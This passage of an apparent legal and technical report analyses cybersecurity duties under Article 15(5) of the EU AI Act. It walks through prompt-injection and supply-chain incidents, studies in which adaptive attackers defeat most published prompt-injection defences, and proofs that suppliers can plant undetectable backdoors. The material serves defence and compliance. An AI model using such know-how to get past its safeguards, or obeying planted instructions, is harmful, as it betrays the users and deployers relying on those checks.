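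Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process for prompts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI promised checks to stop its employees from doing this again. The company also said it would publish its system prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes an earlier incident, in February, when someone changed the prompt to keep Musk and Donald Trump from being named as leading sources of misinformation. xAI blamed that change on an employee who had come from OpenAI.

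Article 15(5) would cover these changes only if employees who exceed their permission count as third parties, which is unsettled.

In Grok's case, the public has only xAI's word that the changes were unauthorised. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed milder even after xAI had removed the February instructions, and suspects that the company was also steering the chatbot by other means. This doesn't show that management ordered either change. But a company embarrassed by its own decision would have a reason to call it tampering, and if the decision was its own, Article 15(5) would not apply. To settle the matter, an authority would need records of who changed the prompt and who approved it.

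The weakness is conventional, since an employee could have edited a rule-based chatbot's replies just as easily. The main remedy is to require a second person to approve each change. This is partly an organisational measure, and Article 15(5) does not mention organisational measures.

Users noticed the May change within hours because the answers were absurd. If an engineer told the CV tool to mark down graduates of a particular university, the rankings would still look plausible, and nobody might notice for months.

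### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's initial report. In June, an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold and transfer the currency. In September, they offered another engineer a fake job. The second interview included a programming assignment containing malware, which Binance's security software failed to recognise.

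On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' computers. They found that one of these computers had permission to deploy software, and nine days later they used it to start the theft. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion and promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

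Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the AI tool the only new element. He told The Jerusalem Post that the infected download, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and broad deployment permission did not require a language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*.

Binance's statement, quoted in ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*, refers to "compromised internal AI tooling", but it is unclear what weakness in the tool the attackers exploited. They may have planted instructions that the tool's model followed, which would be an AI-specific attack. Or they may have used a colleague's compromised computer to ask the tool for something it had permission to do, which would be a conventional failure of access control. In both cases the tool could evidently help one engineer's computer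 take over another's, and it is hard to see why an assistant would need that ability.

### How Article 15(5) would treat the five cases

The table assumes that each system was high-risk and that Article 15(5) applied.

| Case | Weakness | What changed | Who did it | Known harm | Would Article 15(5) apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (EchoLeak), 2025 | Model obeyed text in an e-mail (AI-specific) | Use, in a demonstration | Researchers | None | Yes, as a vulnerability |
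| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Token with excessive permissions (conventional) | Use, though the planted code failed | An outsider | None | Yes |
| Grok, May 2025 | Review process that staff could get round (conventional) | Outputs | Apparently an employee | Conspiracy theory spread to users | Only if staff can be third parties |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Probably stolen publishing credentials (conventional) | Use, as the library collected passwords | Outsiders | Breach at Mercor, extent unclear | Probably |
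| Binance, October 2026 | Undisclosed | Use of the internal AI tool | Outsiders, North Korean according to the FBI | Contributed to a $6.3 billion theft | Yes |

Of these incidents, the attack on Mercor comes closest to involving a high-risk use, because recruitment is on the Act's list of such uses. If Mercor uses AI to rank candidates in the EU, that system could well qualify as high-risk, but there are no reports that the attackers altered any rankings.

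Three of the five weaknesses were conventional ones, which the draft European standard leaves to other standards. A provider that followed only the draft would have prepared for EchoLeak and possibly for Binance, but not for the other three. EchoLeak, the only weakness clearly specific to AI, caused no known harm.

Five well-known cases are not a random sample, so they do not show that AI-specific attacks are harmless. Attackers may so far have found stolen passwords easier to use. Some AI-specific attacks are also hard to notice. Job applicants still hide instructions in their CVs, for example, and each instance harms only a few competitors, who are unlikely ever to learn of it.

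### Do organisations test for attacks?

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known survey of practice, though it is now old. It draws on interviews with 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems from attack. Most of the engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to protect them, according to the summary in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026).

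The sample should have produced a better result than a representative one would. Of the 28 organisations, 22 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government. All 28 had fairly mature machine-learning programmes, and none was a start-up. The organisations also depended heavily on components made by others, as providers do today. Ten bought machine learning as an online service, and only two built their systems from scratch.

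In a second set of interviews, with 72 participants, Boenisch and colleagues found that practitioners had low awareness of security and privacy threats because they put functionality first. This fits the earlier result, but neither study can show how today's providers of language-model products behave.

Comparable figures for 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *Comparative Insights* is based partly on interviews with professionals, but its questions are about attitudes, such as whether people with a background in security worry more about attacks, and whether time, money and ethics influence which precautions firms adopt. The answers may help explain why a firm does not test its AI systems, but they do not measure what share of firms do.

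Such a figure would be of little help to a provider. Recital 74 refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, which can be well ahead of what most companies do. If a survey found that nine out of ten providers never test for prompt injection, that finding would not excuse them.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

Attackers can use AI against any computer system, even one that contains no AI. In November 2026 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked increase in AI-driven attacks since September. Attackers were using autonomous tools designed for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. The incidents included intrusions and disrupted services, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

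The weaknesses were old. The tools typically look for systems reachable from the internet, try lists of weak passwords and misuse the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. The NCSC warned that the tools can take minutes to find a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that they are also cheap to run, because attackers combine them with inexpensive open models or buy access from illegal resellers.

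In May 2025 the NCSC forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027, mainly by improving existing methods, as quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*.

This changes the likelihood of a break-in that a provider has to assume, even if its product stays the same. Suppose the provider of the CV tool has forgotten to delete a test account with a weak password, and each attacker who scans the site has a 0.1% chance of finding it. The chance that someone gets in is about 10% with 100 scans a year and 86% with 2,000. A risk assessment from early 2026 that assumed nobody would look for such weaknesses would now be badly out of date.

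The rise probably matters more for the login page, the upload page and the connections to other software than for hidden text in CVs, since applicants could already paste a sentence into a document without help. Flooding or disabling those pages or connections would alter the tool's performance, the one kind of alteration in Article 15(5) that none of the five cases illustrates.

The NCSC's annual figures cover the year to the end of August 2026, just before the increase, so they are of limited use for measuring it. In that year the centre received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Of these, 337 required its support and 80 were nationally significant.

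Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through a public-facing application, a remote service, phishing or misuse of a valid account. None of these categories is specific to AI, but AI-specific attacks could be recorded under them. For example, someone recording a prompt injection that arrived through the CV tool's upload page might reasonably file it under public-facing applications.

### Why nobody knows the attack rate

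Companies decide much of what the public learns about an incident, and their first accounts are often incomplete. On 23 July 2025 AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change to the Amazon Q extension and that it had not affected any end users. Two days later AWS updated the bulletin and acknowledged that the malicious code had been distributed with the product. After the Binance theft, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported on 30 October that there was no evidence that AI was involved. Binance described the role of its AI tool four days later.

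Accounts differ on how long LiteLLM's malicious packages were available. LiteLLM estimated about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for the English health service, lists them as online from 10:39 to 13:38, about three hours. LiteLLM's advice to users covers installations up to 16:00. A provider that searched its records for only the first 40 minutes could have missed a malicious package installed later.

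Published cases probably overstate the share of attacks that are dramatic and understate the share that quietly change a result. Binance could hardly have concealed a $6.3 billion theft, and anyone can inspect the code of an open-source library, but an employer that discovers an attack led it to interview the wrong candidate has little reason to announce it.

Counts of incidents mix different kinds of event, and whether they include EchoLeak depends on the definition used. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in use, though readers could mistake this for a criminal attack. Aim Labs presented it as the first zero-click AI vulnerability, but Willison considered it a variant of one already found in a dozen products.

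The OECD runs an online monitor of AI incidents and hazards that has the same problem. OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026) covers a product launch, which the monitor includes because harm might plausibly follow. OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) describes AI that prevented harm. The summaries are AI-generated, and the one in OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) presents the exposure of Mercor's customer data as fact, although Mercor had not confirmed losing any. Such a monitor is a good source of examples, but a rise in its entries could just mean more news coverage.

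The biggest obstacle to estimating how likely an attack is is the lack of a denominator, either the number of systems that attackers could have targeted or the number of inputs those systems processed. Nobody publishes either figure for AI systems in general. The study of real CVs by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues is unusually useful because they also counted the CVs without hidden injections.

A provider can estimate how often its own product is attacked. Suppose the provider of a CV tool compares the text the tool extracts with the text a recruiter can see, and finds hidden instructions in 12 of 4,000 applications. The rate is 0.3%, so a customer with 50,000 applications a year should expect about 150 with hidden instructions. The estimate leaves out any tricks the comparison misses, but it is still a better basis for a risk assessment than the number of incidents in the news.

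## Tests of defences and the theoretical limits

The duty in Article 15(5) follows the state of the art, so what a provider must achieve depends partly on how well available defences work. Researchers have broken most of the defences that try to make a language model recognise or resist attacks. Defences that restrict what the system can do after an attack has fooled the model have held up better, but they usually reduce the number of tasks the system can complete.

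### How the main defences work

Data provenance means recording where each training file and pre-trained component came from and who could have changed it. A provider can also store a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This reveals later tampering, but not poison that was in the file from the start. Filtering removes suspicious examples before training. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, however, a developer's ordinary filters let through some of the poisoned web comments.

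Adversarial training teaches the model to respond correctly to attacks. In its strict form, the developer looks for the most damaging attack at every step and trains on that one:

min over θ of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, L the loss, x the input, y the correct answer and δ the attacker's change. Versions that need less computation skip the search and train on a fixed collection of known attacks.

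A classifier is a separate, usually small model that blocks inputs or outputs that look like attacks. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms. Suppose the CV tool receives 50,000 applications a year, of which 150 contain hidden instructions. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of honest applications would block 135 applications with hidden instructions and about 500 honest ones.

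Ordinary software outside the model can limit what the system may do. The provider might let the CV tool send e-mail only to approved addresses, or give it no e-mail function. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes a rule of thumb, the Agents Rule of Two, that generalises Willison's three conditions for data theft. Under this rule, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted content, access sensitive systems and change anything outside itself.

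Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data can be as simple as marking which part of the input is the CV. Stricter designs give the CV to a model without access to tools. Human confirmation requires a person to approve any consequential action, such as sending applicants' files.

### Old attacks and adaptive attackers

Developers often test a defence on a published list of attacks that worked on earlier models. This measures the average success rate of the listed attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. If a filter blocks 990 of 1,000 known attacks, its developer can report an attack success rate of 1%, yet someone who finds one of the other ten can use it every time. The developer may also have used the same list to build the filter, which makes the test even easier to pass.

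*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one and had plenty of computing power. Attack success rates in the original evaluations were near zero for most of the 12, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In a competition with over 500 participants, the participants also broke every defence they faced. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

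*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with a much weaker attacker. The attacker did not know which defence was in place, saw only whether an attack had worked, and had six rounds to improve it. The table combines results from both experiments. The *AutoDojo* figures are for agents based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it works | Success of old attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Tested by |
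|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted and untrusted text | About 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Classifies inputs | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| ProtectAI | Classifies inputs | 7.2% | 15.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Removes instructions from inputs | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
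| DRIFT | Restricts actions, partly by a model's judgement | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |

PIGuard's rate was 71% against the stronger attackers in the 2025 experiment. The agents and tasks also differed, but the gap suggests how much a result can depend on the attacker's effort. A job applicant would have far less computing power and feedback than Nasr and colleagues had, so the 2025 figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. Nasr and colleagues consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

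Old attacks may also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, they succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so every defence added to it looked excellent.

How precisely the user describes the task also matters. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and its details, and in 54.2% when the user had left the action to be determined by a document. "Score this CV against the job description" is therefore a safer request than "deal with the applications in my inbox", because the second lets an attacker present an instruction as an ordinary item of work.

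Other tests had similar results. *PISmith* (2026) examined eight defences and found none that stayed highly useful while resisting adaptive attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to extract secrets from systems with nine different configurations. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception used ordinary code to check each response before the user saw it, and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works well for a secret, because the code can search for known text. It would not catch a false score in the CV tool, because a false 94 looks the same as a genuine one.

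### Training against an attacker that also learns

Nasr and colleagues noted that adversarial training of image models had worked only when developers searched for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack they searched for. OpenAI has since tried something similar on a large scale with language models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to invent prompt injections while training others to resist them, then used the first model's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

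The attacking model successfully attacked all of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 models, but its average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in scenarios that neither model had trained on. In some tests, which used only attacks that had worked before and that GPT-5.6 had not seen in training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as far from solved, and point out that people may think of kinds of attack that their model misses.

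Better attackers can make an old test result obsolete. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used increasingly capable models to write attacks, and the target models' resistance fell as the attackers improved. When Gemini 4 Argon wrote the attacks, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a resistance rate of only 1%. A single test before launch measures a product's performance only against that year's attackers, so providers will have to repeat the test with newer ones to meet the Act's lifecycle duty.

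### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Tests can only show that certain attacks failed, but for some models a mathematical proof can rule out every attack up to a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved such a guarantee for classifiers, in particular those that label images.

The method makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each and lets the classifier vote on them. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the most votes. Each number in the input receives noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the leading class has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no change to the input smaller than R can alter the result:

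R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The proof relies on the fact that changing the input by δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ. In the worst case, this lowers the leading class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). A change of size 0.3 could reduce it from 90% to about 75%, which is still a majority. A change of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, and beyond that another class might win. The proof makes no assumptions about the classifier, so it holds for a neural network of any size.

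In practice the provider has to estimate p by sampling. If the model assigns 900 of 1,000 noisy copies to the leading class, the provider can be 99.9% confident that p is at least about 0.87. It can then certify a radius of 0.56 instead of 0.64.

Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.64 could alter one value by 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by about five levels each. A standard colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Changing each by one level would be invisible, but the change would have a size of about 1.5 and fall outside the guarantee.

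More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues reported these results in 2019 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

| Certified radius | Correct and certified at that radius | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The guarantee is only that the answer will not change, so a wrong answer can also be certified. It does not cover a sticker or rotation that exceeds the radius, although *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports that researchers have extended the method to other shapes of certified region. The guarantee also does not fit text such as a CV, and a certificate for the model would not cover a stolen password.

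### Containing a model that an attacker has fooled

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, a design that offers a different kind of guarantee. Injected text may still fool a model, but CaMeL prevents that text from determining the system's actions. The design builds on Willison's earlier idea of splitting an agent into two models.

Suppose a recruiter asks the CV tool to score the new applications and e-mail the best three to a colleague, Maria. The planning model receives this request and a description of the available tools, but never the CVs. It writes a short program that fetches the CVs, has each one scored and sends the three with the highest scores to Maria. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads and scores the CVs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the provider's security rules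 before every tool call.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). Untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches the system takes, but cannot add a step. Hidden text in a CV therefore cannot make the tool send files to a stranger if the program contains no such step. But the text can still make the second model return a false score, and the program, running as written, will then send Maria the wrong candidate. If the software itself is sound, CaMeL protects the tool's use much better than its outputs.

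The provider's rules matter when the program takes an address from untrusted content. If the recruiter asks the tool to invite applicants at the addresses in their CVs, the plan includes e-mailing strangers, so a rule would have to stop the tool from attaching other people's files.

CaMeL's main drawback is that the agent can no longer complete some tasks, because the planner has to write the program before it has seen the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks and found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that, in a different set of tests with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only about 30% of ordinary tasks.

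*CapLite* (2026) proposes a cheaper successor for small models, which does not depend on a model to write its own security plan. It compares five defences:

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | About 29% | 20 of 13,935 | 93,700 |
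| CapLite | About 29% | 0 | 17,100 |

Without a defence, the agents used 28,000 tokens. The table shows a trade-off between security and usefulness, since agents completed more tasks with the defences that let more attacks through. Token use doesn't follow the same pattern, as CapLite used the fewest tokens of any defence and was also the most secure.

A guarantee for one agent may not hold for several working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. Planted text in the applicant database ended up in the summary. One agent passed the summary to another as part of an instruction. The receiving agent treated the whole instruction as trusted and also e-mailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

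The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In the main security test, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. These percentages are weak evidence because the attacks were old and GPT-5.5 resisted them all without CaMeL. The argument from the design is stronger because it doesn't depend on an attack's wording.

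A simpler measure is to withdraw the tools an attacker could misuse when the agent first reads untrusted content, and never to give them back. The CV tool would lose its e-mail function as soon as it opened a CV. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that this is enough, provided, among other conditions, that the attacker does not control the planner. Another option, described in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), is to let only items such as whole numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list pass from the untrusted side, because these cannot carry instructions. A CV could then supply the number 7 for years of experience, but not a sentence.

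*INFUSE* (2026), however, adapted CaMeL and Progent to its own test environment and found that neither measurably improved security. Progent also cut the rate of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which this was measured. The paper limits its conclusion to these adaptations, but a provider who installs something described as "CaMeL-style" should check that it still provides CaMeL's guarantee.

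Human confirmation also limits damage, if the person notices the problem. The NCSC recommends it along with isolation and tight access controls, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. But agents can act faster than people can review, a problem the NCSC raised in guidance covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A recruiter who has approved 500 harmless e-mails will probably not read the next one closely. Confirmation works best if it is rare and if ordinary software, rather than the model, displays the actual recipient and attachments, because a manipulated model could misdescribe the message.

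### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Defences against prompt injection assume that the supplier has not tampered with the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a malicious supplier can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company could then sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as a different last digit in the loan amount.

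One version uses digital signatures, which software uses to confirm who issued a file. The supplier adds a hidden check to the model that triggers the backdoor only when an input has a valid signature concealed in it. Anyone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the tampered and original models differ. This works for any classifier, but the proof assumes that the bank can only query the model, not examine its code.

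Another version stays hidden even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. The supplier follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers used in it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple types of model, not for modern language models. Both versions rely on certain mathematical problems being too hard for any practical computer to solve, as online banking does.

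Backdoors also affect robustness tests. Even if a training method produced models with no adversarial examples, a supplier could deliver one that looked identical but had an adversarial example for every input. Randomised smoothing partly avoids this problem because it changes how the model is used and makes no assumptions about the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding noise in this way to neutralise backdoors, but it works only if the provider knows how large a change the trigger makes. They also showed that the signature backdoor can survive a little further training.

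Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that outsiders who can only poison training data cannot give a backdoor this kind of secrecy. If poisoned examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. But the examples are hard to get, because a provider who does not suspect a backdoor has no triggered inputs to learn from.

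A provider who buys a model cannot rely on tests alone to rule out a backdoor planted by the supplier. It also has to consider who trained the model, and limit what the model could do if that party turned out to be untrustworthy.

### Can anyone prevent prompt injection?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, who directs platforms research at the NCSC, argued that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, so training, marking and filtering try to impose a distinction between the two that the model does not have. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises against using one where the remaining risk is intolerable.

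*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for one class of defence, a wrapper that rewrites inputs before the model reads them. Suppose the wrapper leaves safe inputs unchanged and never treats two nearly identical inputs very differently. Because it leaves unchanged even the safe inputs closest to the borderline between safe and unsafe, it cannot change the borderline input they approach either, and the result there is not strictly safe. Under further assumptions, some clearly unsafe inputs get through as well. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it does not rule out better training, a different system design or a wrapper that sacrifices some usefulness.

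Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make a broader but informal argument in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. An e-mail might request a travel refund and state that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if the statement is true, but the e-mail is an attack if it is false. The text is the same in both cases, so a filter that sees only the text cannot tell them apart. A defence that ignores all such statements will also ignore the true ones.

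Their experiments support at least the point about filters. They wrote pairs of e-mails that differed in one clause. In one version, that clause claimed an authority the user had not given. Two classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Many defences avoid this problem by allowing only what the user asked for. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 34 could not handle tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. But a system can check a claim without asking a model to judge it. If a CV states that the hiring manager has already approved an interview, ordinary software can look for the approval in the company's records. This works only for claims that someone has recorded, so it resolves only part of the objection.

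People who think that design can contain prompt injection agree with the NCSC more than the dispute suggests. The NCSC article cites CaMeL and recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model. It also endorses the rule that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. Neither side expects a model that cannot be fooled. They differ mainly on how many useful tasks a system can still do once the safeguards are in place, and in results so far, stronger models seem to lose fewer of them.

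### Lowering the chance or limiting the damage

Data checks, adversarial training, marking and input classifiers mainly lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Restricted permissions, strict separation and human confirmation mainly limit the damage. Output checks can also limit the damage if ordinary software can recognise the harmful output.

How much a provider can rely on restricting a tool's permissions depends on what the attacker wants to alter. Suppose 150 applications a year contain hidden instructions, each with a 2% chance of fooling the model. If the instructions were all to e-mail out other applicants' files, the provider should expect three leaks a year, and removing the CV tool's e-mail function would prevent them. If they were all to raise the applicant's score, the provider should expect three false scores a year, with or without the e-mail function. The tool has to produce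 scores to serve its purpose, so restricting its permissions can't prevent false ones. The provider has to make the model harder to fool or have someone check its scores against the CVs.

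## How measures are scaled to circumstances and risk

Article 15(5) requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but gives no method for choosing them. The draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, prEN 18282, supplies one. The provider describes the system and its surroundings, works out how somebody could attack it and what harm would follow, then selects measures, tests them and records its reasons. Most of this is ordinary risk assessment. Deciding when the remaining risk is small enough is harder, and the draft appears to leave much of that decision to the provider.

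CEN-CENELEC sent the draft to the national standards bodies in May 2026 for an enquiry (public comment and a vote) and planned to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. In Germany, the comment period ended on 15 July. The result of the vote does not appear to be public, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still lists prEN 18282 as under development. Even if CEN-CENELEC publishes on time, providers of systems listed in Annex III will have less than eleven months before Article 15 applies to them.

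To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that AI standards with a positive enquiry vote could go straight to publication without the usual formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) adds that small groups of experts were to finish the drafts. A later calendar, described in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), still included short, fixed periods for resolving comments. It is unclear which procedure will apply to prEN 18282. If comments have to wait, errors that people found in the May draft could remain in the published standard.

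Published criticism of the draft itself is hard to find, perhaps because few people have read it. A copy costs at least €149.80 in Germany, and only the contents list, introduction, scope and some definitions are free. The British consultation page, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, showed no comments in July 2026, although people could also send them by e-mail.

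### From circumstances to risks

The provider starts with the system's circumstances. The draft defines these as short-term conditions that shape a risk, and uses "environment" for long-term ones. For the CV tool, a hiring campaign that triples applications in September is a circumstance, while an upload page open to the internet is part of the environment. The clause on circumstances has broader headings than this definition, including operational context and deployment, so a provider should presumably consider both short-term and long-term conditions.

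The same clause covers assets, meaning the things an attacker might target. An annex on AI-specific assets is marked "normative", so it is part of the requirements. The CV tool's assets would include its language model, the examples used for fine-tuning, the system prompt and the recruiters' feedback.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), suggests in its guide to cybersecurity under the Act that the provider also list everyone who works with the system and draw up a matrix showing who has access to which asset. A small company in one of the guide's examples does this with ordinary office software. AESIA counts insiders with inappropriate access among the "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15(5), and says that even legitimate users can carry out third-party attacks. The guide is not binding, but a provider in Spain would be unwise to rely on a narrower reading.

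Next, the provider looks for vulnerabilities in each asset. The draft seems to go slightly beyond strictly AI-specific weaknesses, because it defines an attack in which malicious code runs when software opens a model file. The weakness this attack exploits is conventional under a refined version of Nolte and colleagues' replacement test.

The provider then identifies the threats that could exploit these vulnerabilities. How it labels a threat affects which measures it has to consider. For example, the draft's definition of data poisoning includes false documents that a system looks up while running, although these fit better under what the Act calls adversarial examples. A provider that used the Act's categories might look in the wrong part of the standard.

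The provider assesses the risks by combining the likelihood of each attack with its consequences. The draft allows subjective or qualitative estimates of likelihood, so a provider could write "low" or "high" instead of a number.

The draft contains two definitions of risk that could lead to different assessments of the consequences. One, from the AI Act, concerns the probability and severity of harm. The other defines cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident, with a note that refers to harm to an organisation. If an applicant cheats their way to the top of the CV tool's ranking, the employer may waste an hour on an interview, but the applicant who missed that interview may lose out on a job. A provider that considered only harm to the employer would rate the risk as trivial.

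The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, warned about this before the draft appeared. Its 2024 policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, explains that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas standards for the Act should address risks to individuals. The introduction to prEN 18282 does mention health, safety and fundamental rights, so the provider of the CV tool should count the applicant's loss. CEN-CENELEC should still change the note.

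Under the draft, providers add their findings to the risk management system that Article 9 already requires instead of setting up a separate one. A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers that system.

### Five kinds of measure

The clause on measures takes up about 12 pages and covers the five problems listed in Article 15(5), from data poisoning to model flaws. Under each problem, it has a heading for each of the article's five verbs, 25 in all. The public definitions cover only two of the verbs, "detect" and "control". They define a control as something that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time, which supports reading "control for" in the Act as limiting the harm from attacks that get through.

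Suppose someone submits false feedback to the CV tool, which its provider uses to retrain the model every month. One measure of each kind might be:

- **Prevent:** accept feedback only from recruiters who have logged in, and limit how much any one account can contribute.
- **Detect:** after each retraining, score the same 500 test CVs and look for unexplained changes.
- **Respond:** suspend the account and put last month's model back into service.
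- **Resolve:** delete the false feedback, retrain the model and rescore the applicants it affected.
- **Control:** cap how far a single retraining can move any score, so that an attack nobody notices does limited damage.

The provider may not need all five, since the Act requires them only "where appropriate". If the system stopped learning from feedback altogether, this attack would be impossible and the provider would not need the other measures against it.

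The draft covers threats to generative AI models under a separate heading, in about a page of text that is not divided by the five verbs. That page presumably covers prompt injection. One page seems very little for a provider whose product is a language model that reads strangers' documents.

### Tests and acceptance criteria

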